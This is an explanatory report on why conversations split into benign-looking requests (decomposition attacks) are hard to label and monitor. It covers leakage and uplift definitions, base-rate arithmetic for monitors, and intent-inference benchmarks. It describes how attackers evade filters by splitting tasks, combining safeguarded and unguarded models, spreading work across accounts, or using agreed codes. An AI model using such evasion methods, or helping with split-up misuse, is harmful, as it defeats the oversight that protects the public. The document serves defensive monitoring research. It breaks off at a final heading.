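# Labelling whole conversations as harmful when every message looks benign

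## What is the problem with labelling a conversation in which no message looks harmful?

Companies that run AI chatbots and agents try to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Many also add a monitor, a separate system that reads interactions and flags suspected misuse. People who build or test monitors need example conversations labelled harmful or harmless. For most misuse, the label is easy to defend because at some point the user asks for something the provider forbids. The label is hard to defend when the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. Researchers call this a decomposition attack, and it may span one conversation or many.

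*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) motivates its study of such attacks with two real cases. In one, a US Army soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, just before the vehicle exploded. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Associated Press, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan*, 2025). The Las Vegas sheriff called it "the first incident that I'm aware of on U.S. soil" in which ChatGPT helped someone build a device (MPR News, *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning*, 2025). But anyone planning a holiday party might ask about fireworks, and a hunter might ask about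 ammunition, so a moderator who saw only one of those questions would let it through.

The other case concerns fraud. In February 2025 OpenAI banned dozens of accounts whose operators were applying for jobs under false identities, much as in publicly reported North Korean schemes. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes help at every step of recruitment: tailoring résumés and cover letters to particular job adverts, writing references from invented colleagues, answering interview questions and, once an applicant had apparently got the job, doing ordinary programming work. Honest applicants ask for nearly all of this every day. Four months later OpenAI reported banning more accounts, apparently from several other schemes.

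In both cases, some messages might have given a careful reader pause. The Las Vegas attacker also asked a series of questions about how to acquire and use explosive materials, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). OpenAI said in a statement, which SAN carried in *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan attack*, that ChatGPT "provided warnings against harmful or illegal activities". The fake applicants asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls. A conversation in which no message looks harmful is therefore an extreme case, and real misuse often falls slightly short of it, but close enough that the problem still matters. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that "a meaningful share" of the hostile activity it sees falls in a grey zone of requests, such as translating a text or building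 a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context.

### How moderation normally works

Moderation usually checks one piece of text against one policy and returns one verdict. For example, when a developer submits a text or an image to OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category on a fixed list (harassment, self-harm, violence, advice on illicit acts and so on), along with an overall true-or-false flag. OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example of illicit advice. A question about Arizona's fireworks law or a request to polish a cover letter doesn't fit any of the categories.

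Several deployed moderation systems now read the conversation around a message, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), but a system can read a whole conversation and still judge only its last message. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of moderation models from the Chinese developer Qwen that receive the dialogue so far and then classify the user's latest query or the assistant's response. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) gave moderation models an instruction that displays the conversation and then asks for an assessment of "ONLY THE LAST" message in it. Such a system could in principle flag a harmless-looking message because of what came before. It will learn to do so only if the labels in its training data mark such messages as harmful, which depends on who labelled those conversations and how.

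One might hope to build the verdict on a conversation out of the verdicts on its messages. The simplest rule is to call the conversation harmful if any message in it is harmful. That rule works for what Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call direct harm, where at least one message achieves a harmful aim by itself. Their definition of a decomposition attack rules such a message out. Write *h* for the harmful goal and *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ for the user's requests, and read ⊨ as "is enough to accomplish". Then

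*q*₁ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, but *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*.

All *k* requests are harmless when judged alone, so the simple rule labels the conversation "harmless". Counting the labels, averaging them or giving later ones more weight does not help, because an innocent conversation of the same length has the same labels, and a rule based only on the labels must treat the two conversations alike. They differ in how their requests fit together, which labelling each message separately does not record.

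### What a label can be attached to

A labeller can judge a single message, a conversation, or an account history, meaning all the conversations held under one user account or customer. Single messages are quick to judge and fit the way providers write their policies, but their meaning can depend on context, a problem already familiar from moderating chat between people. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) points out that the same chat line can be innocent or part of an attempt to groom a child, depending on the lines around it. The study therefore grouped its messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each, a length chosen partly to keep the exchange between users intact and partly because neither human reviewers nor language models cope well with very long texts. Where a conversation starts and ends can therefore also be the researcher's decision.

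AI agents act by calling tools such as a search engine or an email program, so the record a labeller judges also contains the tool calls and their results. This full record, usually called a trajectory, gives the labeller more evidence than a chat does because it shows what the agent did as well as what the user asked.

An account's history matters because a misuser can work across several conversations. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who spreads the work over many sessions, so their defender has to track each user under a stable identifier. That helps only as long as the user keeps to one account. The job-application scheme used dozens of accounts. In another case from OpenAI's October 2025 report, each account in a cluster seems to have stuck to one kind of software task, so no single account contained all the work.

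A verdict on a larger unit also doesn't automatically apply to each of its parts. An account that OpenAI rightly bans for fraud may contain a cover letter identical to an honest applicant's. If a dataset marks that letter "harmful" because of the goal behind it, the letter has an inherited label. That label may be correct about the scheme, but the letter's text gives a classifier nothing to learn it from.

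Whether to label messages or whole conversations is a separate question from how an attack unfolds. "Multi-turn attack" covers any attempt to get harmful help over several turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Often the conversation escalates from an innocent start to a request that is harmful on its face. *TRACE* (2026), a rating scale for such conversations, has a level for the messages in between, where the direction has become apparent but a helpful answer to the current message would not yet contain anything harmful. At the next level, a natural answer would have to contain something harmful. A labeller can point to the message where an escalating conversation reaches that level, and two labellers who disagree can at least argue about the same message.

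In a decomposition attack, no message in the conversation is plainly harmful. Pramod and colleagues likewise distinguish escalating attacks, whose later turns are recognisable once the user reaches them, from decomposition attacks, which need no trick to get past the model's refusals as long as the model never connects the pieces. The harmful step may also happen outside the provider's system. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult but innocent part of a task to a strong model with safeguards and the easy but harmful part to a weak model without them. When the task was to produce deliberately flawed software, their best-known pairing succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. The strong model's records from such a run contain a competent answer to a reasonable question. This report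 is about conversations of this kind.

### Why a wrong label does damage

Developers use labels both to train safeguards and to score the finished safeguards. Berlin and Swanda (2026), writing from the experience of a company that sells such safeguards, report in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that small differences in a category's definition can change the share of flagged conversations tenfold. Changes to training data also affect what a safeguard flags. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples in its training data, the model began to pass some borderline texts that it had previously classified as unsafe. If a developer labels decomposition attacks "safe" because each message looks harmless, a monitor trained on those labels will probably pass them too.

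On the scoring side, the label treated as correct is called the ground truth, and every common measure of a monitor is a comparison with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor reads 10,000 conversations of which 100 are truly harmful:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

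Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 990 of 9,900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, here 80 of 1,070, or about 7%. Precision is this low mostly because harmful conversations are rare. On a test set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, the same monitor would flag 80 and 10 of them, for a precision of 89%. Pramod and colleagues give this as a reason not to report precision-based scores from benchmarks, where misuse is far more common than in real traffic. They instead set a tolerable false-positive rate and measure the recall a monitor achieves within it.

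Now suppose the labellers judged each message separately and marked as harmless the 20 harmful conversations that the monitor also missed. Measured recall would rise to 80 of 80, so the monitor would appear to catch all misuse and the record would no longer show its worst failures. If the labellers instead marked as harmless 20 of the harmful conversations that the monitor caught, those correct flags would count as false alarms, and a developer might tune the monitor to stop raising them. Marking harmless conversations as harmful can also make a monitor look better than it is. If the labellers marked 100 of its 990 false alarms as harmful, perhaps because the topic sounded alarming, measured precision would more than double, to 17%, though the monitor hadn't changed.

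Published scores show a similar problem. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with "controversial" counted either as unsafe or as safe. On the prompts in Aegis, a public test set, the largest version scores 91.4 out of 100 if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 76.0 if it counts as safe. On ToxicChat, another test set, it scores 68.9 if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 82.8 if it counts as safe. Only the treatment of "controversial" changes between the two scores for each set, so the people who labelled the two sets evidently drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. They were labelling single prompts, where that line should be easier to draw than in a whole conversation.

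Many studies report AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the measure does not depend on the threshold for flagging. When Brown and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, on single prompts, its AUC was 0.71 on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and only 0.60 on the pieces of split-up tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76. Using the account history, so that a model could weigh a user's most suspicious prompts together, helped some models more than others. Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, while the retrained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

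The 0.60 may reflect the test's labels as well as the classifier. The pieces marked harmful inherited their labels from the questions they were made from, which came from the researchers' own benchmark. Some of these pieces may be indistinguishable from innocent questions, in which case no classifier could or should do well on them when judging each one alone.

Other studies report much better detection. In the simulated agent trajectories of Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message still reached an AUC of 0.90, against 0.96 for one that read everything up to that point. The users' requests had been split up so that they looked harmless, but the agent's own actions often revealed the harm. In the example the researchers describe, the agent ends up using stolen passwords. A good score on such trajectories is therefore weak evidence of how a monitor would do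 on conversations where neither side ever produces an incriminating message. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports AUCs of about 1 for three off-the-shelf systems, two of them very small models, on synthetic conversations. The monitors and tasks differ across these studies, so their scores can't be ranked against each other, and the range from near-guessing to near-perfect is hard to interpret without knowing how each test set was labelled.

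Researchers often check labels by having several people label the same items and measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how often they independently give the same label. The measure usually includes a correction for chance agreement, as in Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement can be low even when the harm is undisguised. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, Berlin and Swanda found that three annotators with the same detailed rulebook did not all agree on the user's intent in about 30% of the conversations in the non-violent crime category. High agreement would not show that the labels are correct either, because annotators who each judged a decomposition attack one message at a time would agree almost perfectly that it was harmless.

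## What would make the label "harmful" correct?

Whether the label "harmful" is correct depends on what it means, and researchers who study decomposition attacks use it in at least four ways. It can mean that the requests add up to a harmful goal, that the answers taught the user something forbidden, that the model helped more than a freely available one would have, or that the user intended harm. Some papers state their definition, while others only imply one by how they build or score a test.

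An invented conversation shows where the definitions differ. An office's AI assistant answers questions about catering orders and the directors' diaries. Its one rule is that it must not help anyone find out about a surprise party in advance. Someone has booked the meeting room for Friday afternoon, and the user, a member of staff, can think of four equally likely reasons: a surprise party for a colleague called Dana, a board meeting, safety training or job interviews. The user asks whether the caterers are bringing food to the room on Friday, and the assistant says yes. The user then asks whether the directors will be in the building, and the assistant says no. Only parties and board meetings come with food, and board meetings and interviews need the directors, so only the party fits both answers. Neither question mentions a party, and people in the office ask both every week.

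### The requests add up to a harmful goal

Pramod and colleagues' definition of a decomposition attack can also define the label: a conversation is harmful if its requests together accomplish some harmful goal *h* and none does so alone. The office conversation qualifies, with "find out about the party" as *h*. An annotator can decide this from the text and a list of goals, without knowing anything about the user. The label would still apply if the user had asked about the printer in between, because the conversation would still include the two requests that matter. Pramod and colleagues extend their definition to attacks that alternate relevant requests with unrelated ones.

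Labelling is difficult because the set of all harmful goals is, as Pramod and colleagues put it, "unknowable in advance". A provider can only work from a written list of forbidden things, which is always incomplete. Suppose another user asks whether the personnel department has reserved a room on Monday and whether Dana appears in next year's phone list. Together, the answers might reveal that Dana is about to lose her job. The office's rule covers only parties, so an annotator following it marks the conversation harmless. If the company adds redundancies to the rule a week later, the correct label for the old conversation changes. Pramod and colleagues conclude that benchmark results probably overstate real safety, because real attackers can think of goals that nobody put in the benchmark.

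Judging a conversation by its joint content can also label too much as harmful. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) represents a forbidden text *w* as *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where the *e*ᵢ are permitted pieces and *S* is the structure that fits them together. Any text breaks down into letters, and a model that may not output letters is useless, so a forbidden text can always be built from permitted pieces. Read literally, the definition would then cover a great many long conversations. The paper also points out that this is absurd in practice, because someone who knows which letters to put in which order already has the text and learns nothing from the model. A sensible label has to separate what the conversation contributed from what the user brought to it.

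### The answers make a forbidden conclusion more certain

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, make that separation by comparing the adversary's beliefs before and after the conversation. If the adversary gives a forbidden conclusion the probability *p* beforehand and *p*′ afterwards, the "impermissible information leakage" is

*p*′ log (*p*′ / *p*).

The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final belief makes the larger rise count for more. With base-2 logarithms, the larger rise scores 2.85 bits and the smaller one 0.03 bits.

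A provider that wants to limit leakage has to decide before it knows how the answers will turn out, so the paper also defines an expected value:

*L* = Σᵢ *P*(*z*ᵢ) Σⱼ *P*(*c*ⱼ | *z*ᵢ) log₂ [*P*(*c*ⱼ | *z*ᵢ) / *P*(*c*ⱼ)].

Here *i* runs over the sets of answers *z* that the adversary might receive, and *j* runs over only the forbidden conclusions *c*. If *j* ran over all possible conclusions, the formula would give mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Glukhov and colleagues leave out the permitted conclusions because the provider doesn't object to a user becoming certain of them.

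In the office there are four possible reasons for the booking, each with probability ¼, and only "party" is forbidden. The question about food gets a "yes" half the time. A "yes" raises the user's belief in a party from ¼ to ½, which scores ½ × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. A "no" lowers the belief to zero and scores nothing, so the expected leakage is 0.25 bits. After both questions, there is a ¼ chance that the user is certain of the party, which scores 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Otherwise the user has ruled it out. The expected leakage is now 0.5 bits, the most that any conversation could leak about this secret. Mutual information is higher because each answer halves the number of possible reasons, whichever way it turns out:

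| | After the question about food | After both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected impermissible leakage | 0.25 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 2 bits |

If the booking turned out to be for safety training, the mutual information would still be two bits, even though nobody wanted to keep the training secret. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) uses mutual information between what a model reveals and the property an attacker wants to learn, and derives from it a minimum number of queries for a successful attack. That is a reasonable way to estimate an attacker's effort, but as a test of harm it would also count information that isn't secret.

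Decomposition attacks rely on many answers that each leak little, and a theorem in the 2024 paper bounds the total leak. If each answer leaks at most *ε* in expectation, then *k* answers leak at most *kε* plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another once the secret is fixed. When the secret fully determines every answer, as in the office example, this term is zero. The two answers there leak 0.25 bits each, so together they can leak at most 0.5 bits, and they do leak that much.

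But the bound can fail. Suppose the user initially assigns a probability of 10% to a party, 40% to a board meeting, 40% to training and 10% to interviews, and the assistant answers only these two questions. Either answer alone then leaks 0.1 bits in expectation, but the two together leak 0.33, more than the 0.2 that the theorem allows. The error in the published proof is a late step that sums over all conclusions instead of only the forbidden ones. The corresponding bound for mutual information does hold. For the leakage measure, a provider that keeps each answer under a limit cannot bound the total by multiplying that limit by the number of answers.

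Turning leakage into a label requires choosing a cut-off and knowing what the user believed beforehand. If a user had already seen an invitation to the party, the same words from the assistant would leak nothing. In the experiments of Glukhov and colleagues, the adversary was itself a small language model, so they could read its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to each option in a multiple-choice question. No provider can do this with a human user. They used 35 biology questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, all of which a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. With one of the two adversary models, splitting up the questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak, and set off the filters about a third as often.

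Honest users also gain information. One defence in the paper withholds answers at random, often enough to keep the expected leakage below a chosen limit. The assistant would have to answer the question about food only 40% of the time to reduce its leakage from 0.25 bits to 0.1, and the person laying the tables on Friday would go without an answer as often as anyone else. The paper proves that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

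### The model helps more than a free one would

Brown and colleagues compare the attacker's success with what the attacker could have managed anyway. They define misuse uplift on a set of harmful tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*ₐₜₜₐcₖ(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*).

*r*_attack is the share of the tasks that an attacker completes with the help of a strong, safeguarded model. *r*_weak is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when someone simply asks it to. Suppose the catering orders and the diaries are in large, messy spreadsheets that all staff can open. A free model with no rule about parties misreads them and names the right reason for a booking 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four. Given the assistant's two answers, the same model names the right reason 95% of the time, an uplift of 70 percentage points.

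A success rate is measured over a set of tasks, so this definition can label a single conversation only as an example of its kind. The baseline is also a model rather than the actual user, so someone who has already seen an invitation counts the same as someone who hasn't. The formula doesn't determine which tasks are harmful, because it takes *T* as given. Brown and colleagues fill *T* with tasks that well-guarded models refuse, so the label again depends on the provider's list of forbidden goals.

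A label based on uplift can also expire. Once a free model can read the spreadsheets as well as the assistant does, *r*_weak rises to 95% and the uplift falls to zero, even though the conversation is the same. With real models this could happen within months. Brown and colleagues assumed that open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, trail the best closed ones, but they noted that the gap was closing. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general capability index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the October lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. These figures measure general or cyber ability, not success at any particular misuse, so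 they show only roughly how long an uplift label might last.

However, better free models don't always reduce uplift, because they may also make better use of what the strong model provides. Jones and colleagues tested several weak models on their flawed-software task, alone and with the same strong model, Claude 3 Opus. Their success rates imply that Claude's help added 4 percentage points for Llama 2 13B, which never succeeded alone, and about 41 for the larger Llama 2 70B. It added only 6 for Mixtral 8x7B, which already completed a quarter of the tasks alone. An annotator who saw only Claude's side of these runs could not tell which of the three figures applied.

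Brown and colleagues argue that uplift can remain even when attackers have equally good models. A provider may run the same model a hundred times faster than an attacker's computer can, or connect it to tools and data the attacker lacks. A weaker safeguarded model may also be better at one part of the task. They add that a weak model can stand in for an unskilled person, whose abilities don't improve with each new release. These are good reasons to keep measuring uplift, but in each case the label depends on what else the attacker has.

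*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) combines uplift with joint content. It admits a task to its benchmark only if the task is harmful as a whole, needs several dependent steps, splits into steps that are each benign, and is too hard for a weak model without safeguards. The last condition removes tasks that an attacker would have no reason to split up. This is a sensible filter for a benchmark, but whether a task qualifies depends on which weak model the researchers tried.

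### The user meant harm

Most people would probably say that the office conversation is harmful if the user wanted to spoil the surprise. On this definition, the same questions and answers would be harmless if the user were laying the tables and wanted to know whether there would be plates to clear and whether to keep the directors' parking spaces free. If the user did want to spoil the surprise, the conversation would be harmful even if the booking turned out to be for safety training, because the attempt counts. The label depends on who was asking and why, which the transcript may not record.

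Jones and colleagues explain why the model's own output may not be enough to determine whether a conversation is harmful. In their formal set-up, an adversary can query several models in turn and wins as soon as any of them produces the malicious output. The weak model can be the one that produces it, so a perfectly aligned strong model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output itself. Their experiments covered flawed code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets. GPT-4 judged most of the results and also simulated the people the tweets were meant to manipulate, so the experiments are better evidence that combining models works than of how often it would work in practice.

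They conclude that safety needs new definitions, and that developers should reassess a released model whenever a new one appears. But they do not propose treating every useful output as harmful. Their example is a model that is good only at explaining things, such as what a server's logs show. It could help an attacker whose own model can't interpret the logs, but also the people trying to repair the server.

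The 2023 paper reaches a similar conclusion about filters. If a user requests each permitted piece in a separate conversation, a filter on any one conversation has access to neither the other pieces nor the structure *S* that joins them. Even if the provider has defined perfectly which texts it permits, the filter can only confirm that each piece is permitted. Reading all of the user's conversations together would recover the other pieces, but *S* may exist only in the user's head.

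Glukhov and colleagues also prove that even a single text can be impossible to judge by its content. If the model can follow instructions to encode its output, and the user may know any code, then any permitted text could stand for a forbidden one, as when two friends have agreed that "the printer is broken" means "there is a party". A filter meant to block the forbidden meaning in every possible code must block everything or nothing. For computer programs, they add Rice's theorem, a result that no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program does. Both are worst-case results. Most users have no secret code, and Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers because their memory is limited. But in ordinary labelling too, the meaning of a text can depend on what its reader knows.

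If the correct label depends on the user's purpose, identical conversations can need different labels, which complicates training a monitor. If one in a thousand people who ask about the food and the directors is a spoiler, the training data will contain 999 copies of the same conversation labelled "harmless" and one labelled "harmful". All the labels are correct, and a monitor that sees only the text can do no better than give that conversation a score of 0.001. Real conversations usually contain more clues, but experiments are needed to show how far they narrow down the user's purpose.

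The table applies the four definitions to variants of the office conversation. Except where noted, there is a party, the user doesn't know about it, and free models can't read the spreadsheets. The cut-off for information gained is an arbitrary 0.3 bits of expected leakage, and any clear uplift counts as harmful.

| Variant | Joint content | Information gained | Uplift | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
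| A would-be spoiler asks both questions | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| The person laying the tables asks both questions | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless |
| A spoiler who has already seen an invitation asks both questions | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| A spoiler asks both questions after free models learn to read the spreadsheets | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |
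| A spoiler asks only about the food | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| A malicious gossip asks the two questions about Dana's job, which no rule covers | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |

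## How much do harmless-looking messages reveal about intent?

A labeller who goes by the user's purpose usually has to infer it from the text. One way to do this is to treat misuse as a hypothesis and each message as evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the amount by which a message should shift the odds:

odds after = odds before × *P*(message | misuser) ÷ *P*(message | anyone else).

The two probabilities form the likelihood ratio, which is 1 if misusers and other people are equally likely to send the message.

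Suppose, with invented figures, that one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, and that an account sends five messages, each of which a misuser is three times as likely to send as another user is. If the messages are independent evidence, together they multiply the odds of misuse by 3⁵ = 243, from 1:99,999 to about 1:412, or a probability of about 0.24%. A labeller who marked every such account "harmful" would be wrong about 400 times for each time they were right. It would take eleven such messages to make misuse more likely than not.

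The probability also depends on how common misusers are at a given service. Where one account in 1,000 belongs to a misuser, the same five messages give a probability of about 20% that the sender is one, so two providers could reasonably disagree about identical conversations.

A low probability can still justify action. If missing a misuser is a thousand times worse than checking an innocent account, a provider should check an account with a 0.24% chance of belonging to a misuser. But deciding to check an account doesn't establish that its user did harm. If a dataset labelled every checked account "harmful", a monitor trained on it would predict that nearly everyone who writes such messages is a misuser.

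### Why the messages are not independent

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among innocent users, sending one of the messages doesn't make the others more likely. But people ask several questions because they are working on something. In the office example, the person laying the tables asks about the food and then about the directors because both questions are part of the same job.

Suppose misusers are three times as likely as other people to have a certain kind of project, everyone with that project sends all five messages, and nobody else sends any of them. A misuser is still three times as likely as anyone else to send each message. But after the first message, the other four are certain to follow whether or not the sender is a misuser, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore 3 instead of 243, and the probability of misuse is 0.003% instead of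 0.24%.

Dependence between messages can also make them more revealing. Suppose 30% of misusers and 10% of other people ask each of two questions. Misusers who ask one always ask the other, but only 0.1% of other people ask both. Asking both then has a likelihood ratio of 300, whereas multiplying the separate ratios gives 9. If such combinations exist, a monitor that reads whole conversations can detect misuse better than one that reads single messages. To find them, a provider must know how often each group sends each combination. It can count combinations in ordinary traffic, but it can study only the misusers it has caught, who may be unusually careless.

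### What a flag is worth

The same arithmetic applies to a monitor's flags. At the first misuse rate above, 10 of every million accounts belong to misusers. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate (also invented figures) would flag 9 of them and about 10,000 other accounts, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 9 in a million.

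Computer security researchers studied this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* adds that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and proposes policies for when to respond.

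One such policy is to wait for further evidence. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates checked the flagged accounts, it would leave about 8 misusers and 100 others flagged, and a third would leave about 7 misusers and 1 other. But monitors given the same text tend to make the same mistakes, so if the first flags an innocent project, the second probably will too.

Published error rates are well above 9 in a million. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a monitor that caught 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5% of deliberately difficult harmless records. Pramod and colleagues set their limit at 10%. These rates apply to passages or single records, and an account may contain many. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations and its errors were independent, an innocent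 user with 20 conversations would have an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

A false-positive rate also depends on whose messages the monitor reads. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary prompts from one public collection. At the same setting, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from another collection. On the million accounts above, those rates would produce 20,000 to 36,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

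Very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service and calculated that, in three of six categories, only 18% to 36% of its flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. The service raised no false alarms in the other three categories, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English examples, so the true rate could have been 3.2%, and at that rate only one flag in five would be correct. By the same reasoning, a developer would need to test several hundred thousand harmless accounts without a false alarm to establish a rate of 9 in a million. The service was weakest where the harmful act had not yet become a request, such as when someone tries to move a conversation to another platform.

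### Inferring intent from one prompt

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested whether a written description of the user's intent helps a classifier. They built AIMS, a dataset of borderline prompts, by selecting prompts from the public collection WildGuardMix that a group of three classifiers gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Six students wrote one-sentence descriptions of what users wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to "harmful" or "safe". AIMS contains 1,724 of these annotations on 1,275 prompts.

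Students who labelled the same difficult prompts agreed moderately on which were harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The new labels differed from WildGuardMix's for 27.5% of prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

Training on the descriptions helped a little. With the same prompts and training method, the average F1 score on five other test sets was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with the students' labels and descriptions. In a separate comparison, a model rewarded only for correct labels scored 0.818, and one also rewarded for describing the intent faithfully scored 0.836. Training a model to prefer the students' description to a plausible wrong one was less reliable. Ordinary training scored 0.792 and the selected run scored 0.812, but ten runs averaged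 only 0.795.

AIMS covers single prompts and defines "intent" narrowly. Its guidelines told the students to identify what information or output the user wanted, and to assume nothing about the user's motives beyond what the text supports. The rule is sensible, but under it the question about Friday's catering is described as "The user wants to know whether there will be food," whether the user is a spoiler or is laying the tables. A classifier could learn to write that sentence perfectly and still be unable to tell the two users apart. Dual-use requests, which serve both legitimate work and misuse, were among the errors that remained under every training method the researchers examined.

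*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same but the wording makes the purpose benign, malicious or deliberately unclear. Human annotators agreed in 97.8% of their judgements that the unclear versions had both a plausible benign use and a plausible harmful one. The researchers then paraphrased each unclear prompt and gave the versions to 20 models. On average, a model answered some paraphrases safely and others unsafely in 25% of the sets. The paraphrases added no evidence about the user, so better inference about intent could not explain the differences.

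### Inferring intent from a whole dialogue

Longer conversations contain more evidence of intent, and *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models use it. The benchmark has 12,032 dialogues about everyday scenes, some with a picture and some in text only. Each dialogue has three user messages and is paired with another that shares two of them. The user's goal is harmful in one and harmless in the other. In the gradual type, the first two messages are the same and the third points to the goal. One such pair concerns a photograph of people near a cliff edge, and its harmless version ends with a question about safety equipment. In the other type, the first message reveals the goal and the two questions that follow are the same.

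The models had to choose the user's goal from four descriptions: the harmful goal, the harmless one and two wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of the 15 models.

| Model | Gradual, harmful | Gradual, harmless | Goal clear at start, harmful | Goal clear at start, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 74.8 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7 | 77.3 | 96.0 | 73.0 |
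| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.1 | 93.7 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 24.6 | 81.3 | 41.1 | 84.7 |

All four models recognised harmful goals more often when the user had stated them at the start. In the gradual dialogues, Claude Opus 4.5 found more of the harmful goals than GPT 5.2, but it also mistook the matching harmless dialogues for harmful ones about three times as often. The smallest model found harmful goals in gradual dialogues no more often than guessing would.

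These scores also give a rough likelihood ratio. GPT 5.2 identified the harmful goal in 74.8% of the harmful gradual dialogues and could have chosen it in at most 7.5% of the harmless ones, for a ratio of at least 10. That is useful evidence, but by itself a ratio of 10 would raise the probability of misuse only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000. Newer models may do better, but the test listed the harmful goal as an option, whereas a monitor has to infer the goal without a list.

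Liu and colleagues also added safety instructions to one of the smaller models, Qwen3-VL-8B. One set of instructions raised its average score for responding safely to harmful dialogues of the second type from 2.9 to 4.1 out of 5, but the share of harmful goals it identified in those dialogues fell from 76% to 54%. The model became more careful without getting better at recognizing what the user wanted, so a model's refusals are a poor substitute for labels of intent.

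*TRACE* trains a model to check for signs of manipulation before each answer, make the best case for a benign and a hostile reading of the conversation, and score how plausible each reading is. The model found signs of manipulation in 4% of attack dialogues at the first message and 85% by the seventh, and in almost none of the harmless dialogues. The increase suggests that evidence accumulates over a conversation. But most of the harmless dialogues in the training data were about non-sensitive topics, and the attacks all pursued goals from two public lists of harmful requests. Distinguishing an attack from a chat about an ordinary subject is much easier than distinguishing a malicious user from a harmless one when both ask the same plain questions.

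### What happens when users explain themselves

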